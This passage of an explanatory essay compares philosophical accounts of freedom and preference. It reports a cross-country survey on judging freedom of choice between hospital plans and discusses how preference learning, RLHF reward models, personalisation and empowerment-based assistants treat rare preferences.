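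Dowding and van Hees criticize the definition in *Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom* (2007), though they also see why preferences are a poor foundation. They call the difficulty that Bob's case illustrates "Berlin's problem", after the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, but argue that leaving preferences out also produces counterintuitive results. They suggest describing the constraints on a person partly by the intentions of the people who constrain her.

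A case shows why intentions might matter. Suppose one woman misses a train because a stranger bought the last ticket, and another misses it because a clerk refuses to sell tickets to women. Other people prevented both from travelling, so by the pure negative definition both were unfree to take that train. Many people would say that only the clerk restricted anyone's freedom, and a theorist who looks at intentions can explain the difference.

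Relying on intentions also causes problems. A caretaker who locks a workshop for the night without checking it may trap a woman inside without intending to. If only deliberate constraints counted, she would not be unfree to leave. And if a government said it had closed the medical schools to save money, a theorist would need to know what ministers were really trying to do before deciding whether Bob had lost any freedom.

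The full title of Carter and Kramer's reply to Dowding and van Hees distinguishes how changes in preference can affect freedom from how they cannot. The pure negative definition implies a similar distinction. Suppose a prisoner stops wanting to escape, and his guards notice and leave the door unlocked. If they would now let him walk out, he is freer than before, but because his change of mind led them to behave differently, not because he is content. If they would still stop him the moment he tried, he is as unfree to leave as he was behind a locked door, even though he is content to stay.

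The definition still doesn't determine how much freedom Bob has lost. Costella reports that Carter distinguishes freedom from freedom of choice, and thinks the literature on ranking opportunity sets measures only freedom of choice. The distinction helps describe someone with only one career open to her. She has no choice of career but is free to follow that one, so it would be odd to say she has no freedom at all.

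A defender of the pure negative view can say that the ban on medicine is worse than a ban on one brand of soap because freedom to practise medicine is more valuable. This is close to Cote's position that better options make freedom more valuable without increasing its amount. But the defender then has to say what makes one freedom more valuable than another, and if she appeals to what people want or could want, she will have to choose an admissible set of preferences. A council that keeps preferences out of its definition of freedom still has to work out whether the foundry is worth saving.

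### How people compare sets of hospitals

Whether preferences belong in the concept of freedom at all may partly depend on how people use the concept. According to Cote, economists agree on what inflation is even though they disagree about how to measure it, whereas people who disagree about how to measure freedom are disagreeing about what freedom is. If he is right, evidence about ordinary judgements has some bearing on the dispute.

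Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, collected such evidence in March 2021 from 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each national sample was representative by age and gender. Participants read about two identical men, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who each needed minor surgery and four days in hospital. Their insurance plans gave them different hospitals to choose from. All the hospitals had equally good doctors, but their ratings differed for comfort and the quality of their other staff.

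Participants compared 15 pairs of plans that each included one to three hospitals. For every pair, they said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which man had the better plan all things considered. The table gives their answers about freedom and the better plan for four of the pairs. Each hospital's staff rating is listed first, followed by its comfort rating.

| First plan | Second plan | Who has more freedom? (first / second / same) | Which plan is better? (first / second / same) |
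|---|---|---|---|
| 80/80 | 60/60 | 42% / 3% / 55% | 87% / 3% / 11% |
| 80/75 | 80/75 and 71/89 | 6% / 79% / 15% | 8% / 60% / 32% |
| 70/90 and 71/89 | The same two and 20/30 | 15% / 55% / 30% | 28% / 25% / 48% |
| 70/70, 50/71 and 72/65 | 81/92 | 69% / 24% / 8% | 16% / 73% / 12% |

The last row shows how differently people answered the two questions. Most participants thought that a man with three mediocre hospitals had more freedom than a man with one excellent hospital, but even more thought that the man with three hospitals had the worse plan.

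Ferreira and colleagues then matched each participant to the one of 23 theoretical rules that best fitted their 15 answers, allowing for some random answers. When judging freedom, 68% of participants fitted rules that depend mainly on the number of options, including 38% who fitted the plain count. Another 11% fitted rules that value a set mainly by the option the person actually prefers most, or by the quality of its best option, and 3% fitted rules based on potential preferences, such as Foster's effective freedom ranking. The matches were fairly close, since the average participant's answers looked random in about three of the 15 comparisons.

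For the question about the better plan, the shares were 16% for counting rules, 37% for rules about the best option and 16% for potential preferences. The fit was looser, with about four or five random answers each.

The pattern for freedom held in every country. After adjusting for differences such as age and education, the researchers estimated that counting rules would fit from 57% of people in Japan and China to 81% in Portugal. The order of the questions had a modest effect. The plain count fitted 34% of participants when they had to name the best hospital before answering about freedom, and 42% when the freedom question came first.

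The researchers also looked for people who value freedom for its own sake. They picked out the comparisons in which a participant said one plan offered more freedom but its best hospital was no better than the other plan's. In 48% of these cases, the participant still judged the plan with more freedom to be better overall. About 85% of the people who had at least one such case made that judgment at least once.

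Ferreira and colleagues argue that uncertainty about what Mr Green and Mr Yellow want can't explain this, because the pattern continued when the added hospital was plainly worse than those already available. Of the participants who thought that adding the 20/30 hospital increased freedom without improving the best option, 49% preferred the larger plan. Some of them may have had a practical reason that the ratings don't capture, such as wanting somewhere to go if the better hospitals were full. The researchers think a similar reason, that the extra hospital might be closer to home, is unlikely given its low ratings.

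These results count against the claim that potential preferences capture what people ordinarily mean by freedom of choice. They fit better with Carter and Kramer's separation of freedom from the value of options, and with van Hees and Wissenburg's proposal to discuss the two separately. But people do give quality some weight when they judge freedom. In the first row of the table, each man has only one hospital, so a plain count gives them equal freedom, but 42% of participants said that the man with the better hospital had more. When the researchers added a third hospital to a plan with two good ones, 67% saw more freedom if the new one was slightly worse, and 55% did if it was terrible.

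The survey can't show that counting is the right standard. A theorist who rejected potential preferences because only 3% of people judge freedom by them would be applying a prevalence cutoff to standards instead of preferences. She would have to explain why a philosophical view needs a minimum number of supporters. Ferreira and colleagues claim only that people's attitudes matter for whether a policy is politically feasible and democratically desirable.

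The setting also limits what we can infer. A choice among three hospitals for a four-day stay is not much like a choice of career, and people who count the available hospitals might not count the available ways of life. Participants also judged on behalf of strangers, so their answers don't show how much they would give up to have more options themselves.

The survey also did not test the standards that Bavetta and Peragine, Binder, and Costella propose. Participants did not know what Mr Green was aware of, which identities he had or what he cared about, and neither man's preferences changed in response to losing an option. To test people's judgements about adaptation, researchers would need a story in which Mr Green's insurer drops his favourite hospital and he later says he never liked it much.

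## How preference-learning systems face the same choice

A researcher who asks people about Mr Green's hospitals can leave open what he wants, but a program that books a hospital for him has to guess. Engineers who build such programs to learn from people's choices have to decide which preferences to treat as possible and what starting probability to give each one. This is mostly just analogous to choosing an admissible set, because most of this work tries to find out what people want rather than how free they are.

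### Starting with a prior

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers the goals or rewards that would explain someone's behaviour. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a version that starts with a prior, the probability the program gives to each possible preference before it observes the person. The program also needs a likelihood, the probability that someone with a given preference would behave as this person did. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

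Suppose a careers program uses the shares in Jill's town as its prior: 60% for P1, 36% for P2 and 4% for P3, the ordering that puts bell-casting first. It offers her a choice between a short course in bell-casting and one in another trade three times, and she picks bell-casting each time. Assume that someone with P3 would pick bell-casting 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time, perhaps out of curiosity. Each choice is three times as likely under P3, so the three together multiply the odds on P3 by 27, from 4/96 to 108/96, a probability of about 53%.

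| Bell-casting courses chosen | P3 starts at 4% | P3 starts at 0.01% | P3 starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.03% | 0 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.09% | 0 |
| 3 | 53% | 0.27% | 0 |
| 9 | 99.9% | 66% | 0 |

A preference with a prior of zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero. If the engineers leave out P3, the program must treat every bell-casting course as a slip by someone with P1 or P2. The slip is equally likely under P1 and P2, so after nine courses the program still has its starting probabilities of 62.5% for P1 and 37.5% for P2.

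A low prior is a much smaller handicap. Even a preference that one person in 10,000 holds becomes the most likely explanation after nine choices. Jill can't overcome a low frequency weight in a measure of freedom this way, because nothing she does makes her taste more common.

The engineers also have to decide how the program uses its probabilities. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim showed in 2011 that a program that averages over all possible rewards can recommend behaviour inconsistent with what the person did. In Jill's case, for example, P3 is more likely than P1 and P2 combined after her third choice, but averaging the careers' scores with the new probabilities gives engineering 2.29 and bell-casting 2.06, so the program would still recommend engineering. Bell-casting overtakes it only after a fourth choice.

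Leaving out rare preferences has two benefits, even though each does little harm in a prior. A shorter list is faster to search, and because many different preferences can explain the same behaviour, it also leaves fewer to choose between. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers a learner restricted to a set of "likely" reward functions, which contains the true one with probability 1 − δ. If the paper's other conditions hold, the learner finds a function equivalent to the true one with probability at least 1 − δ.

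If the set leaves out only P3, δ is 4% for a random resident of Jill's town. The guarantee is then 96%, but all the failures fall on the same 40 people, however long the program observes them.

### One model for everyone

Many chatbots learn from a large group of people instead of one. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that scores responses, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of about 1.1 gives 75%.

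In the standard method, the scores don't depend on who is rating. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) compares this to assuming a single user with the population's average preference. No amount of evidence about Jill can then help her, because the model can't treat her comparisons differently from anyone else's.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but that the model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is. They proved that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the standard method averages over hidden context in a way that ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to each of the others, and ranking by it is equivalent to a well-known voting rule.

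In Jill's town, 64% of people prefer engineering to teaching and 96% prefer it to bell-casting, an average of 80%. Teaching averages 66% and bell-casting 4%. Frequency weighting, using the earlier scores for Jill's careers, gives engineering 2.6, teaching 2.32 and bell-casting 1.08. Each of these is 1 plus twice the career's average, so the two methods rank single careers identically. They differ when several careers are open, because frequency weighting counts each person's own favourite, whereas a chatbot with one reward model recommends the same career to everybody.

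The Borda count can also go against a majority. Suppose 60% of a town ranks engineering first, teaching second and bell-casting third, while 40% ranks teaching first, bell-casting second and engineering third. Engineering gets 60% against each of the other careers, so its average is 60%. Teaching gets 40% against engineering and 100% against bell-casting, so its average is 70% and the model ranks it first. If the model's developers had not asked about bell-casting, engineering would have come first.

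The result also gives raters a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer bell-casting to teaching, teaching's average would fall to 40% and engineering would win.

Preference learning can also serve a minority badly when they have a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagined a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing this information and 20% gain 20. Showing it gives an average gain of 3.2, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

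If the low-income students gained only 2 units each, showing the information would produce an average loss of 0.4, but the comparisons would not change. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The standard method recovers it in some cases, for instance when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option.

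Their partial remedy was to fit a range of scores to each response instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the responses when fitted to the helpfulness data alone and 77% when fitted to the harmlessness data alone, but 53% when fitted to both. A pooled model can therefore show that raters disagree without information about who they are, but it still can't show which side Jill is on.

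Whether a 4% minority should have only 4% of the influence depends partly on why a company consults raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgement, raters who supply evidence the designers lack, and raters who have their own authority, like members of a small legislature. Representation contributes to fairness most directly when raters have authority. Some people also think that, in that case, minorities should have some influence even if they are too few to qualify for a seat. If ratings are instead evidence of what an individual user wants, the user's own choices should eventually outweigh them.

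### Personal models and rare preferences

Newer methods fit the scores to each user. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that no single user supplies enough comparisons to train a whole model, so these methods estimate a few numbers for each person from a handful of choices. *LoRe* (2025), for example, learns a shared set of basic reward functions from many users. For a new user, it keeps those functions fixed and learns only the weight she gives each one.

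The fixed set limits what the method can learn about her, much as a prior does. Suppose it contains only pay and working with children, and bell-casting scores lowest on both. The model then can't accurately describe a bell-caster who loves craftsmanship. The version in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) allows negative weights, so the model might fit her choices by giving pay a negative weight. It would then recommend other badly paid jobs, including ones that involve no craft.

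In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested how well such methods serve people with rare preferences. They measured how often each reward model correctly predicted which of two responses a user preferred. Random guessing would score 50%. For the Personal-LLM dataset, they defined the minority as the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support among other users. For a second dataset, DSP, they compared minority and majority styles of preference.

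| Method | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| GPO (personalised) | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF (personalised) | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight for minorities | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

A score of about 31% is worse than guessing, which suggests the pooled model was predicting the majority's choice for people who wanted the opposite. Personalising the model didn't reliably help, since GPO did even worse than the pooled model for the Personal-LLM minority. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to common preferences, which still dominate the training data even when the model can in principle represent rare ones.

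The paper's own method, PAFO, first trains a model on everyone's comparisons, then copies it for each minority group and trains each copy further on that group's comparisons. Finally, it trains a single model to reproduce the right group's predictions for each comparison. This final model can be used without knowing a new user's group. The aim is a Pareto improvement, in which some groups gain and none loses. PAFO achieved this on Personal-LLM and came very close on DSP, where the majority's accuracy was 0.04 percentage points below the pooled model's. But on Personal-LLM the minority's accuracy was still 16 percentage points below the majority's.

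These users were simulated. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Personal-LLM dataset creates them by blending eight existing reward models. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on PRISM, a dataset of ratings from human annotators. The method sorted users into groups that had between 18 and 930 comparisons each. Its accuracy was 65.32% averaged over comparisons and 65.21% averaged over groups, so it was not noticeably less accurate for small groups overall. But a small group need not have unusual preferences, and a person with unusual preferences might be placed in a large group that fits her badly.

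Researchers also need a cutoff to decide who belongs to a minority. Dong and colleagues count someone as a minority user if she agrees with the majority vote less than half the time. One of their datasets, P-SOUPS, has no minority by this test, even though its users disagree about every pair of responses, because every user agrees with the majority between 51% and 59% of the time.

The same study also found that personalisation could reduce performance on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. A company might therefore have reason not to learn some preferences, even if it could learn them accurately. It would then need a standard for which ones to refuse, and any such standard invites the charge of paternalism.

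### Leaving out some of the answers

Engineers can also filter preferences before training begins. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't express a real preference, because people often make up an answer on the spot or read the same question differently. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

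Removing inconsistent raters resembles Gauthier's proposal to count only stable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the raters' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. If it had been random noise, removing these raters should have changed few clear verdicts. Removing them to clean the data therefore also changes what the chatbot learns to treat as harmful.

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tried helping people form more considered preferences instead. A language model asked each user to criticise examples of an agent's behaviour and reflect on what they wanted, and a second model used the conversation to judge new examples. In studies with 30 participants, its judgements were 9–12% more accurate than those of a version without reflection. However, the questions may influence the preferences they are meant to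 bring out.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a more troubling filter, used to build a reward model for a particular country. The method uses a global model to score pairs of responses that people in the country have compared. It drops the pairs on which the country and the global model agree, then gives less weight to those on which they diverge, because strong disagreement might make the country's model too biased. But strong disagreement may also be what most distinguishes the country's preferences, and the method weights those preferences according to outsiders' tastes.

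### Assistants that keep options open

An assistant can also help someone without guessing what she wants. *AvE* (2020) proposed training assistants to increase a person's control over her surroundings, measured by how strongly her actions influence what happens next. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that increasing this kind of control can also serve a person's goals, but the simplest form of the argument still needs a prior, because it assumes that every possible reward function is equally likely.

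Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power using a list of possible goals, each of which is a set of outcomes she might want to bring about. The assistant estimates the probability that she would reach each goal if she tried, squares it, and adds up the results. Her power is the base-2 logarithm of the total, so someone who can reach any one of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits of power. Squaring favours reliable options, so a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth 0.

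Heitzig and Potham (2026) present a revised version of the theory in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They say that Sen's capability approach inspired their measure, so here the link to the literature on freedom is their own. They avoid a list of fundamental capabilities because it is difficult to compile. Instead, they require the goals to cover every possible state of the world and give every goal the same weight, without considering how popular or reasonable any goal is.

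If Bob can become either a doctor or a farmer, he loses 1 bit when medical education is banned, whichever career he now prefers. If Jill has three careers open to her, she loses about 0.58 bits if either the bell foundry or the teaching colleges close.

A measure of power that covers every possible state counts the prisoner's option of being shot, so unlocking his door can increase his power at that moment. Heitzig and Potham expect that if an assistant also considers future power, it will provide the means of self-harm only if its model predicts that the person will most probably not use them. On this account, being shot is bad because it destroys later options, so nobody has to call the wish to be shot unreasonable. Heitzig and Potham offer this as a hypothesis, without a formal analysis.

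The effect of equal weights also depends on how finely someone divides the goals, which Heitzig and Potham acknowledge as a source of distortion and manipulation. If we list civil, mechanical and electrical engineering separately, Jill has five goals instead of three, and closing the teaching colleges costs her 0.32 bits instead of 0.58. They suggest making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a separate list. But someone still has to decide how detailed the model of the world should be, and a model that distinguishes many kinds of engineering but only one kind of teaching would have the same bias.

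More options don't always mean more power, because people make mistakes. With the squared probabilities, power is highest at about *e*^β − 1 options, where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. If β is 3, that is about 19 options, and she would get the one she wanted only about 53% of the time, which seems a poor result for an assistant meant to help her.

In the 2025 paper, the researchers tested their approach in a small simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from her goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open square as an equally possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The test shows that an assistant can be useful without guessing a goal, but the case was easy because opening the door made more squares reachable and cut off none.

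Conflicts are more likely when several people are involved. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how an assistant that increases its user's control can reduce a bystander's. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives extra weight to people with little power. With their 2025 setting, no gain to one other person who already has two options can justify taking away someone's last choice between two options. But the loss can be justified if two others each go from two options to eight. The parameter for aversion to inequality would have to rise from 1 to about 10 to protect one resident of a town of 1,000 against any gain to the other 999.

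Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise between keeping options open and learning what someone wants. The assistant would start with no knowledge of the person's goals, update a prior as it observed them, and weight each goal by its current probability. If medicine and farming start out equally likely for Bob, he loses 1 bit from the ban. Once his behaviour has raised the probability of farming to 96%, he loses only 0.06 bits from the same ban. Designers could adjust how quickly the assistant learns and unlearns his goals, which would determine how long his old wish to be a doctor still counted.
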